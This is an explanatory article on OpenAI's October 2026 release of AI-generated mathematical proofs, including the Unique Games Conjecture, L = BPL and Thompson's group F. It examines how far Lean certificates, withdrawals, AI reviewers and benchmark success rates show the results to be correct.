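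Dor Minzer, a leading researcher on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Quanta Magazine in *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) that some people had expected someone to disprove it eventually. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer had found a surprisingly fast method for unique games, though it did not run in polynomial time. Opinion shifted in 2018, when Khot, Minzer, Muli Safra and others proved a related statement that implied a weaker version of the conjecture, with 99% replaced by about 50%. Barak called the result very strong evidence that the full conjecture was true.

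OpenAI's manuscript closes the gap between 50% and 99%. It shows how to turn a standard NP-hard logic puzzle into a unique game in polynomial time. If the puzzle has a solution, some labelling satisfies almost all of the game's rules. Otherwise, every labelling fails almost all of them. A fast way to tell the two kinds of game apart would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Proofs of this kind usually encode each label as a long table of bits and test the table by checking a few entries. The test must accept almost every table that encodes a label and reject the ones that don't. According to Xie, the model's main invention is a new encoding with a specially designed kind of random noise. The noise almost never changes what a genuine table decodes to, but it disturbs false tables enough for a theorem from the 2018 work to complete the proof. The unique game is enormously larger than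 the original puzzle, so the theorem does not contradict the fast method of 2010.

Xie also reports that OpenAI had not asked the model about the conjecture in this case. In the summary of the model's reasoning, it came up as a step towards a different question, about the limits of semidefinite programming. Fortnow's index lists separate manuscripts that prove the Max-Cut limit without using the Unique Games Conjecture. Another covers Vertex Cover, where the task is to choose as few nodes as possible so that every connection touches a chosen one. A simple method never chooses more than twice the minimum number of nodes, and the manuscript proves that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

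The proof came with a Lean certificate, so specialists argued mainly about whether anyone could understand it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. On the night of the release she texted him that the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and that nobody could read it without an AI's help. She called the encoding "alien craziness" and still thought there might be a proof using a more natural one. She had never doubted that the conjecture was true, though many of her colleagues had, and the proof showed she was right.

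### A 95-page paper in three days

Minzer, now a professor at MIT, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof of the conjecture and could announce it any day. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he first thought the message was a joke. He and two students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had finished a major related proof a few months earlier but were still writing it up. They posted all 95 pages on 14 September, with a note that the mathematics was complete but they were not yet satisfied with the writing.

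Their paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), is about a looser kind of game, in which up to four labels at one end of a connection can go with the same label at the other. "Perfect completeness" means the problem stays hard even if you know that some labelling satisfies every rule. A unique game is easy in that situation, so the Unique Games Conjecture does not imply their theorem.

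The theorem has a consequence for colouring networks, which the Chinese site Huxiu describes in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Even if a network is guaranteed to be colourable with three colours so that no two neighbours match, it is NP-hard to find a valid colouring using up to 100 colours, or any other fixed number.

The October release included a stronger theorem, about 2-to-1 games with perfect completeness, so the three researchers had the best result of this kind for about three weeks. Their proof is still the one that people wrote and can explain. Minzer had spent seven years on the problems behind it.

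Computer scientists can now remove the words "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture" from many older theorems, but the assumption still appears in new work. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from late October, studies Max-Cut in networks where each node has a limited number of connections. It still lists Unique Games, which Khot proposed, as a conjecture and bases its hardness proof on it. No simpler proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared yet.

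### Equations with solutions in fractions

The equation y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as the tenth of his famous problems, for a procedure to determine whether any given equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication has such a solution.

If an equation has a solution, a computer can find it by trying every possibility in turn, but if it has none, the search never ends. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

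The same question for fractions stayed open. Fractions are in some ways easier than whole numbers, even though there are more of them to try. You can divide, which often simplifies things, and some kinds of equation have a reliable test for solutions in fractions but none for solutions in whole numbers. A general test for fractions would have been very useful to number theorists, who spend much of their time looking for fractional solutions.

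The obvious plan was to find extra equations that have a solution exactly when a fraction x is a whole number. A test for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which the 1970 theorem shows is impossible. Such equations exist for other properties. For example, a fraction x is zero or positive exactly when it is the sum of four squares of fractions, so one extra equation can force x not to be negative. But nobody could find equations that force x to be whole, and a conjecture by Barry Mazur implies that there aren't any.

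The model's proof does not use them. As Xie describes it, the proof assumes there is a test for whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and uses that test many times to settle a single question about whole numbers. The procedure runs two searches side by side. One tries whole numbers in turn and will find a solution if there is one. The other builds equations in fractions, one after another, and applies the test to each. The proof shows that if there is no whole-number solution, the second search must eventually reach an equation with no solution in fractions, and the procedure can then stop and answer "no".

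A test for fractions would therefore give a test for whole numbers, which cannot exist, so there is no test for fractions either. The number of equations the second search will need can't be known in advance, but it is always finite, so the proof still works. Mazur's conjecture could still be true, since the proof doesn't use an equation to pick out the whole numbers.

The theorem applies even to equations in which no term has more than four unknowns multiplied together. It does not rule out tests for particular families of equations, which most mathematicians were already trying to find.

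This proof had no Lean certificate when Xie surveyed the release in October, and it depends on more unchecked material than the others. It needs two other manuscripts from the release, one of which relies on a preprint that the number theorist Jack Thorne posted in August. If Thorne's preprint contained a mistake, the proof would need a replacement for that step.

### Coin flips and very little memory

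Suppose you are in a maze with a million rooms. You can't mark the rooms you have visited, and you have only enough paper to write down a few room numbers. If there is a way out, you will almost certainly find it within a reasonable number of steps by choosing a corridor at random in every room.

The class L contains the problems that a computer can solve using only a fixed multiple of log n bits of memory, where n is the size of the input. For an input of a trillion symbols, log n is about 40. The class BPL contains the problems that a computer can solve with the same memory if it can also flip coins and is allowed a small chance of error. The question is whether coin flips let the computer solve any problems that it couldn't solve without them.

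In 2004, Omer Reingold showed how to find the way out of the maze without flipping coins and with hardly more paper, as long as you can walk along every corridor in both directions. For problems in general, the standard way to remove the coin flips, due to Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou, needed more memory, about (log n)^1.5 bits, which is about 250 when log n is 40. Others had improved on this only slightly since the 1990s.

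The October release includes a proof that L = BPL, so a fixed multiple of log n bits of memory is always enough. Replacing the coins requires estimating how likely the original computer is to answer "yes". Saks and Zhou did this by working out where the computer will probably be after 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on, and storing some random bits for each level. According to Xie, the model's method uses one short random string for the whole calculation. A string that short has few enough possible values that a computer can try them all, so it doesn't need to flip any coins.

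Aaronson calls this one of the great conjectures about removing randomness, though he adds that nobody seriously doubted it was true. A group of researchers had been working on a proof. The theorem won't make anything run faster, because it is about memory, and an algorithm without coin flips could take far longer. It also leaves open whether coin flips let a computer solve more problems in polynomial time. And it doesn't help with a maze whose corridors are one-way, where random wandering can also fail.

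### Slightly below n log n

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes only slightly more than n log n steps, and they guessed that n log n was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019, which seemed to settle the question.

The fast methods rely on the Fourier transform, which takes a list of n measurements, such as a sound recording, and works out how much of each frequency it contains. Since the 1960s, programmers have computed it with a method that takes about n log n steps. This method is one of the most widely used algorithms in the world, and no one had found an asymptotically faster one.

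OpenAI's model found algorithms faster than n log n for both problems. Aaronson gives the new running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". With that exponent, the saving on an input of a trillion digits is less than one part in a trillion, and the extra work the method needs would far exceed it. Halving the work would require an input whose length is a number with too many digits to write down in the observable universe.

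This result won't speed up everyday computing, but the exact limit matters to theorists because n log n had seemed a natural stopping point. Now that someone has gone below it, even by this tiny amount, there is no obvious reason for the limit to be anywhere near n log n.

### Quantum operations from yes-or-no answers

In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked a question about quantum computers that they called the unitary synthesis problem. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and the operations it can perform on them are called unitary transformations. Most unitary transformations on n qubits would take exponentially many steps to carry out.

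The question is whether the computer could perform any operation in polynomial time if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers yes-or-no questions. The oracle's answers can be chosen to suit the operation. Researchers knew that an oracle was enough to prepare any quantum state, but an operation is harder because it has to work correctly on every possible input.

The October proof shows that the answer is yes, "the opposite of what most of us expected", Aaronson writes. The question comes up in physics, for example, where researchers have asked how hard it is to decode the radiation a black hole gives off. If the only difficulty is answering ordinary yes-or-no questions, theorists can use what they know about ordinary computation to study the decoding problem. But the proof gives no efficient way to build the oracle, so it doesn't make such tasks feasible.

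### Thompson's group F

The Boone–Higman conjecture, one of the group-theory problems that OpenAI worked on, has had far less public discussion than the result on Thompson's group F. A group is a collection of moves that you can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and connects two questions about a group: whether a computer can always tell if two sequences of moves have the same effect, and whether the group fits inside a certain kind of larger group that can't be broken down into smaller ones.

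Each move in F cuts a line of length 1 at fractions such as 1/2, 3/8 or 5/16, then stretches or shrinks each piece by a power of two so that the pieces still fill the line in the same order. Richard Thompson introduced the group in 1965, and it has since appeared in several areas of mathematics.

In 1979 Ross Geoghegan asked whether F is amenable. A group is amenable if you can average over all its moves in a way that gives the same answer when you first combine every move with some fixed move. Groups without such averages are behind the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a ball into a few pieces and reassembles them into two balls the same size as the original. Mathematicians usually show that a group is not amenable by finding a free group inside it, meaning two moves whose combinations never cancel unexpectedly. F doesn't contain one, so that method fails. Over the years mathematicians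 announced proofs that F is amenable and proofs that it isn't, and then had to withdraw them.

The model's proof that F is not amenable is five pages long. Its main tool is a 1983 theorem by Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld about a ball in infinitely many dimensions. If you move the points of an ordinary ball continuously and keep them inside it, at least one point ends up where it started. Benyamini and Sternfeld showed that in infinitely many dimensions, a well-behaved map can keep every point inside the ball and still move each one by at least some fixed distance.

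In Xie's account, the proof assigns a point of this ball to each way of cutting up the line. To find the point for a given cutting, you take many separate stretches of the line, average the points that belong to them, and apply the map to the average. If F were amenable, you could average over the group so that any pair of separate stretches looked like any other pair, and the average point would hardly change from one level of cutting to the next. The map would then have to barely move this average point. But it moves every point by at least the fixed distance, so F can't be amenable.

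## Are the proofs correct?

Because many announced proofs about Thompson's group F have failed, specialists would normally spend months on a new one before trusting it. According to Xie, this proof came with a Lean certificate that defines the group from scratch. A sceptical reader can therefore skip the five pages of argument and check only that the theorem in the Lean file is really about F. In October most of the papers had no certificate, and without one, someone has to read the whole proof.

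### What a certificate guarantees

Lean expands a proof into full detail, then passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks it. The kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign or a missing case, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The certificate also covers the earlier theorems that the proof relies on. An ordinary paper can cite a result from 1983 without proving it, but in Lean that result also needs a proof that the kernel accepts. OpenAI's certificate for the Unique Games Conjecture has 475 files, partly because it proves older results again, including the PCP theorem, the starting point for most work on how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems.

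A file can still pass without containing a complete proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about the August results, lists what to look for. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful in drafts, and add new axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A one-line command reveals both. The kernel could also have a bug, so careful reviewers also run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote. In the files Xie inspected, OpenAI had switched off an optional second check of this kind. This is a small gap, since anyone can download the files and run the check.

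None of these checks can tell you whether the theorem in the file is the one you care about.

### Nine lines about the zeta function

The formal statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the easy one to check. Leech and colleagues point out that it is nine lines long and uses the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library of formalized mathematics. The theorem is that if the real part of s is greater than 7/8, then ζ(s) is not 0. Anyone who has learned a little Lean can read the formal statement and see that it makes the right claim.

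The only definition not shown is that of zeta, which OpenAI didn't write. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe building this part of Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They used it to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, and also formally stated the Riemann hypothesis. If the definition described some other function by mistake, it would be unlikely to yield the classical theorems.

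Leech and colleagues also link to a replication of the check, so readers no longer have to take OpenAI's word that the file passes. A rerun can't show that the nine lines state the right theorem. Since November there has been another reason to believe the theorem, because the full Riemann hypothesis implies it.

The proof that L = BPL is at the other extreme. Its formal statement has to describe a computer with several tapes, limited memory and a supply of coin flips, and Xie notes that the names in its 39 files are obfuscated. Readers therefore have to work out each definition's purpose from the code, when normally they could guess it from the name and then confirm the guess.

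### Statements that don't match

Readable names can also mislead. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the October release. The manuscript HyperbolicObstruction is about a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape made by gluing triangles together), but the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in the notes that come with the file.

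How much an omission like this matters depends on the theorem. If the claim is that every shape of some kind has a property, dropping a condition makes the theorem stronger, and the original follows from it. If the claim is that a shape with certain properties exists, dropping a condition makes the theorem weaker. The certificate might then be for a three-dimensional example that doesn't answer the original question.

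Another of their examples comes from a different Lean project, on statistics. You can think of the theorem as describing a fair game played in rounds, where your winnings in each round average zero given everything you know beforehand. An early version of the Lean code had an index off by one, so it also required you to know your winnings before the round began. Winnings that you know in advance and that average zero must be zero, so the theorem that the kernel had correctly checked applied only to games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything.

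A good way to catch this kind of mistake is to try out the definitions on simple cases. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes the instructions given to an AI auditor, which suggest doing this and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. Someone who had tried the theorem above on a coin toss would have found that it didn't apply.

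The amount of reading is often manageable. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool that identifies which of these affect the theorem's meaning selected 14.

AI can help check whether formal statements match their sources, but it isn't reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time. Many of the statements came from places where a project had already needed a correction, so they were probably harder than average. But another OpenAI model supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain. The two models may make some of the same mistakes, which would inflate the score.

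Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. Xie's survey, from about the same time, offers a partial check. It covers 38 families and lists 19 as having a certificate for the main result. Xie had AI read the formal statements for those 19, and it judged 17 faithful. For the Mahler conjecture, about the volumes of convex shapes, it had inspected only the symmetric case, and it hadn't compared the statement of the zeta theorem. Signal Desk reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge were less satisfied and called the match between code and papers inconsistent. These accounts can both be true, since Xie chose the most famous problems, and OpenAI may have taken more care over those.

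### Forty-two per cent of what?

News reports and blog posts often give the share of certified results as 42%. This is a share of manuscripts. Signal Desk reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 41.7%. Leech and colleagues put the 42% next to the number of problems, 372, which would give about 156 certified problems if the percentage applied to problems.

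The share of problems with a certificate for the main result in October is less clear, but it was probably between a third and a half. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs, and Xie's figure of 19 out of 38 is half. Dividing 300 by 372 to get 81% would be wrong, because one family can contain several certified manuscripts.

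Counting by family also obscures which results have been proved in Lean. OpenAI's files on the ionization conjecture, which is about how many extra electrons an atom can hold, contain two Lean developments with more than 1,000 files between them, but both are for companion papers and neither proves the conjecture. Fortnow's index puts a "Lean" badge on any family that has a formalization, so a badge doesn't guarantee that the headline result has been formalized. Counts can also be too low. Xie found four families with Lean proofs that OpenAI had left out of its own catalogue.

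*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes a finer count based on the definitions, lemmas and theorems in each paper. Nobody seems to have made such a count for the October release.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single mistake, a wrong sign. It broke an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. One of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the shapes that polynomial equations can describe. The release also includes a proof of a larger special case of the conjecture. Xie checked that proof and found that it doesn't cite the withdrawn papers.

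OpenAI had revised more than a dozen other manuscripts by 8 October and 14 by 10 October. Xie's snapshot from about 11 October still lists all 372 families, so the withdrawals hadn't removed any problem entirely.

No later tally seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how many papers OpenAI has repaired or withdrawn since. When Calegari wrote on 1 November that some of the papers were wrong, he may not have meant the three that OpenAI had already removed. Formal proofs have also turned up for more of the results. Xie at first found no certificate for the main result on Erdős's conjecture about sums of reciprocals, which predicts when a set of numbers must contain long evenly spaced runs. Xie later found a link to one in the repository.

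Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and adding the 14 repairs makes it 2.4%. These percentages depend more on how much people had read in four days than on how many mistakes there are. Readers can't find an error until they reach it, and many of the papers are long and on subjects that only a few dozen people know well.

### How one error spreads

The sign error in one paper also invalidated two others that relied on it. The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a much more important result, could fail in the same way because it also relies on another paper.

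Its argument uses elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation whose solutions in fractions number theorists understand better than those of most equations. It relies on two supporting manuscripts to get the right curves. One, which Xie lists as "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2", connects certain objects in number theory to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. The other presents a theorem for working out from indirect evidence whether an elliptic curve has infinitely many solutions in fractions. The modularity paper uses Thorne's August preprint, which no referee had checked.

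The theorem depends on four documents, and a serious mistake in any of them could leave it without a proof. If, as an illustration, each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 81%.

A mistake in one of the supporting papers wouldn't necessarily invalidate a later proof that cites it. The later proof might not use the faulty part, or someone might find another way to prove the same step. Sometimes a proof doesn't need the paper it cites. The four-dimensional Kakeya paper cites OpenAI's three-dimensional paper for a lemma that, according to Xie, comes from work other mathematicians published earlier in 2026.

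The file name of the elliptic-curve paper is dated 7 October, the day after the release, which suggests that OpenAI had already replaced the original version. Anyone who had started checking the Hilbert proof on the first evening would have had to compare the two versions.

Most of the famous results don't depend on other papers in the release. Of the 38 families in Xie's survey, only two have main results that clearly do. Both are about elliptic curves, and one is on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Certified results are safe to build on. The quasi-Riemann theorem is certified, so the four other papers in the release that cite it, by Leech and colleagues' count, can't inherit a mistake from its proof, though they may have mistakes of their own.

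### What readers found in the uncertified papers

The most systematic evidence about OpenAI's uncertified proofs comes from another AI system, OSVerify, which Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. OSVerify first splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists anything that might be wrong with each one. It then checks each suspected error separately to decide whether it is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The approach relies on models being much better at judging a specific objection than at judging whether a long proof is correct.

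Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the mistakes nontrivial and says that experts confirmed them, but that the main conclusions survived revision. One of the 11, a paper on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, is part of the October release and had no certificate. Some of the others may come from different OpenAI releases.

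Eleven papers on central problems aren't a random sample, but if the other uncertified papers resemble them, most contain at least one mistake that needs fixing, and most of their theorems are true anyway. The 14 repairs in the first four days would then be a small fraction of those needed.

OSVerify misses errors too. In tests on solutions to the First Proof problems, it caught 58% of the invalid solutions when run with a deliberately weak model and allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. Other AI checkers can do worse. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, another question about elliptic curves. Several leading models found nothing wrong with the proof in twelve rounds of checking, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft. It is encouraging when an AI reviewer finds no mistakes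 in a paper, but this is much weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean certificate.

Some of the papers are hard for anyone to check because they rely on large calculations. One claims that a quantum system with six levels has at most three mutually unbiased bases, which are measurements chosen so that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the results of the others. The proof depends on a C++ program that ran for about 75 minutes using ordinary rounded arithmetic, and on some 70 pages of hand-derived limits on the rounding errors. A referee would have to check both, and for one condition would also have to inspect the machine code that the compiler produced. OpenAI did formalize a weaker result, that there are at most five such bases. Another paper, on a problem in topology called the Kervaire invariant, needs about 1,700 lines of detailed calculation. It includes a section on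 reproducibility but no code.

According to Signal Desk, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said everyone else could read work that might be wrong, wait for somebody else to read it, or wait for a formalization.

### Are human papers any better?

Nobody has checked a large set of human preprints and the October papers in the same way, so there is no direct comparison. The available evidence suggests that small mistakes are normal in human mathematics too.

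The best evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. In seven of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the most selective journals in the field, the main theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and an expert reader would supply them without noticing. Experts also made mistakes in 11 of the formal statements they wrote, so mismatches between a paper and its Lean version are not unique to AI.

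The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing a famous theorem about finite groups. Quanta Magazine reports that all were minor and correctable. Outside mathematics, *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI research. It found an average of 5.9 per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 suspected mistakes they checked. Most of these papers are experimental, so the average can't be applied to proofs.

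OpenAI's papers seem to have the same general pattern as human ones, with many small mistakes and few fatal ones. Leech and colleagues also call repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. But the *Annals* papers had all been refereed, unlike any of OpenAI's. And a reader who finds a gap in a human preprint can write to the author, who has usually thought about the problem for years and often knows how to fill the gap. If she writes to OpenAI about a gap in one of these papers, the company has to ask the model.

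### Formalization gets faster

Until recently, a formalization could take years. As recently as May 2026, Meta released what it described as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors.

In early September, Anthropic announced that a large group of its AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. Experts who examined the code concluded that it worked. Buzzard wrote that he now expected to see modern research formalized "on the fly". On 9 November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours, roughly nine times as fast.

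Axiom Math announced four large projects in early November. The biggest was the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person had ever understood all of it. The other projects were the Weil conjectures, seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that Axiom had "done impressive things".

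The ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, followed on 10 November. Harald Helfgott had announced a proof in 2013 and later corrected some problems in it, and the full argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. It had gone more than a decade without a thorough check.

Most of the roughly 420 October manuscripts that had no certificate look small next to projects like these. Someone still has to pay for the computing, and OpenAI has promised more formalizations without giving a date. Formalizing the proof on Hilbert's tenth problem would take more work than its 62 pages suggest, because it would also mean formalizing in Lean the two results it uses from the release and whatever those results use from Thorne.

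## What do the number and difficulty of the solved problems show?

The evidence so far suggests that nearly all the October theorems are true, but mathematicians can still disagree about how much they show about the model's abilities. Some judged the model by its best proofs and by how many well-known problems it had settled at once. Others wanted to know which problems OpenAI had given it and how often it had failed.

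### Reading down the list

According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, thought a person who had done this, apparently meaning the quasi-Riemann proof, would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October results at Fields Medal level.

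Many specialists were impressed by the list of solved problems alone. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a blog post that collected gut feelings in the first few days, includes one from the group theorist Xiaolei Wu. He wrote that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in his field, including one on Thompson's group F that he had tried many times with ChatGPT. He noted that at least the Whitehead conjecture was still open. He had expected a day like this to come about a year later.

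Henry Wilton named three problems on the list that he cared a lot about and said there were at least ten more. Omer Reingold's 2004 maze algorithm was a big step towards removing randomness from small-memory computing. He joked to Aaronson that he had said nothing about Navier–Stokes because he had never worked on it, but realised things were serious when they came for his own problem.

Hardly anyone had read the proofs at this point, and Wilton hadn't looked at any in detail. But a specialist can know that her colleagues have spent decades on a problem without reading the proof. Wu noticed that some people were still saying the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, and felt he was already past that stage.

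Leech and colleagues estimate that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, or 18%, as ranked in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models, including some from OpenAI, produced that ranking by comparing problems two at a time, and ProofAtlas warns that it isn't an expert consensus. I wouldn't trust such a ranking to separate the 200th problem from the 300th, but I doubt that 90 obscure questions could have got onto it.

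### Nine per cent of an unpublished list

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 result families, which is 9.3%. The company classifies fewer than two-thirds of those families as full solutions.

| Outcome, by OpenAI's count | Families | Share of 372 | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special case solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
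| Other progress | about 37 | 10% | 0.9% |
| All published families | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |

The model fully solved about one problem in 17. In October, between a third and a half of all families had a Lean certificate for the main result. If the same share of the full solutions had certificates, 2% to 3% of the problems had a certified full solution.

Whether that is a lot depends on the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI hasn't published the list. Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems", while The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) calls them only "research problems". The second description is safer because ProofAtlas chose its top 500 from a pool of 1,273, and a list three times as long as that pool probably includes many questions that few people have heard of.

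Wilton complained that OpenAI had shared neither its failure rates nor how it selected the problems. The overall failure rate can be calculated from the figures above, but he is right about the selection, which matters more. For example, a model could average 9% by solving 30% of the easier problems and 1% of the hardest ones.

The 372 may not all come from the 4,000, either. The model found its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, while working on a different question.

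### What counts as a special case

Some of these special cases are very broad, though critics can fairly object to counting special cases as results. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, connects the fractional solutions of an elliptic curve to the behaviour of a function built from the curve. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), two of the October families together prove the conjecture's full formula for almost all quadratic twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. You make a quadratic twist by putting a fixed number in front of the y², as in 5y² = x³ − 2. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as more twists are counted.

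The conjecture is still unsolved because of the exceptions. But if the two proofs are right, they matter more than many of the full solutions. Neither had a Lean certificate when it was released. The result for one of the two families also proves a conjecture that Dorian Goldfeld made in 1979.

Improved bounds are just as hard to classify. Fortnow lists a result on multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had reduced this to roughly n^2.37, and many suspect the minimum is close to n². The October result reduces it to n^2.25, which is a huge improvement by the standards of the subject but leaves open what the minimum is.

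At the easier end, solving a new special case of a problem can be routine. In ProofAtlas's 6 October edition, 243 of the 500 problems are open but already have some cases solved.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Measuring a success rate properly requires choosing the problems beforehand and reporting every failure. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, did this with older models. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of Erdős's problems. He had criticised people for treating the whole site as a test of AI, because many of the problems are obscure. For this benchmark, he picked the 68 conjectures he found hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open in August. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

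Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access, a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the attempt cost $405, so the result doesn't count towards the score. This was the oldest problem in the set. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős asked how small the largest of n numbers can be if every selection from them has a different total, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. He conjectured that it can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known examples had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like.

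Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, and the extra attempts brought the total to more than $220,000. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, or 7%. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, all four at another, two of four at Erdős's 1931 problem, and one of three at each of the remaining two. It also made 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures, between two and five at each, and resolved none of them.

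Those 14 successes fell on five conjectures, but they would have been spread over about a dozen if every attempt had had the same chance of success. A success rate of 3% or 9% therefore mostly reflects how many problems on a list a model can solve, and running the model again on the rest may not help much.

The benchmark makes OpenAI's 9% figure easier to believe. The $300 budget is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for an October result, and the October model was considerably stronger than Astra. It also didn't have to write its proofs in Lean, which can cost more than finding the argument. Nobody seems to have published the October model's score on all 68 conjectures, but the October release settles at least one that Astra couldn't, the conjecture that the plane needs exactly five colours.

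Bloom admits that his choice of problems reflects his own taste. Seven of them are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so one good idea might settle several at once.

### From 45% to 9%

Leech and colleagues note that the October rate is lower than the 45% OpenAI had reported earlier, but they don't explain what the 45% measured. At 45%, 4,000 problems would have produced 1,800 results. The model is very unlikely to have become five times worse in a few weeks, so the two figures probably measure different things.

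A different list of problems could explain the whole gap. On 21 September OpenAI said the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. If those were the 45% it solved, the company had tried a little over 220. This is a guess, but people choosing 220 problems tend to pick ones that look solvable, and they can't be as selective with 4,000. Removing 2,000 of the failures from the October list would double the success rate to 18.6% without any change in the model.

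OpenAI may also have allowed more computing or more attempts per problem in the earlier test, or counted partial progress more generously. Nobody can tell until OpenAI publishes both lists.

The 2%, 45% and 9% rates don't establish a trend, because each comes from a different list and the 2% is based on the August rumour.

### Problems with answers a program can check

Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July. Each asks for something a computer program can check, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a table is very hard to find, even though a program can check one in a moment.

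Epoch AI marks individual problems as solved and gives no overall score. In August it provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. The day before, it had credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, because one of the solvers said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

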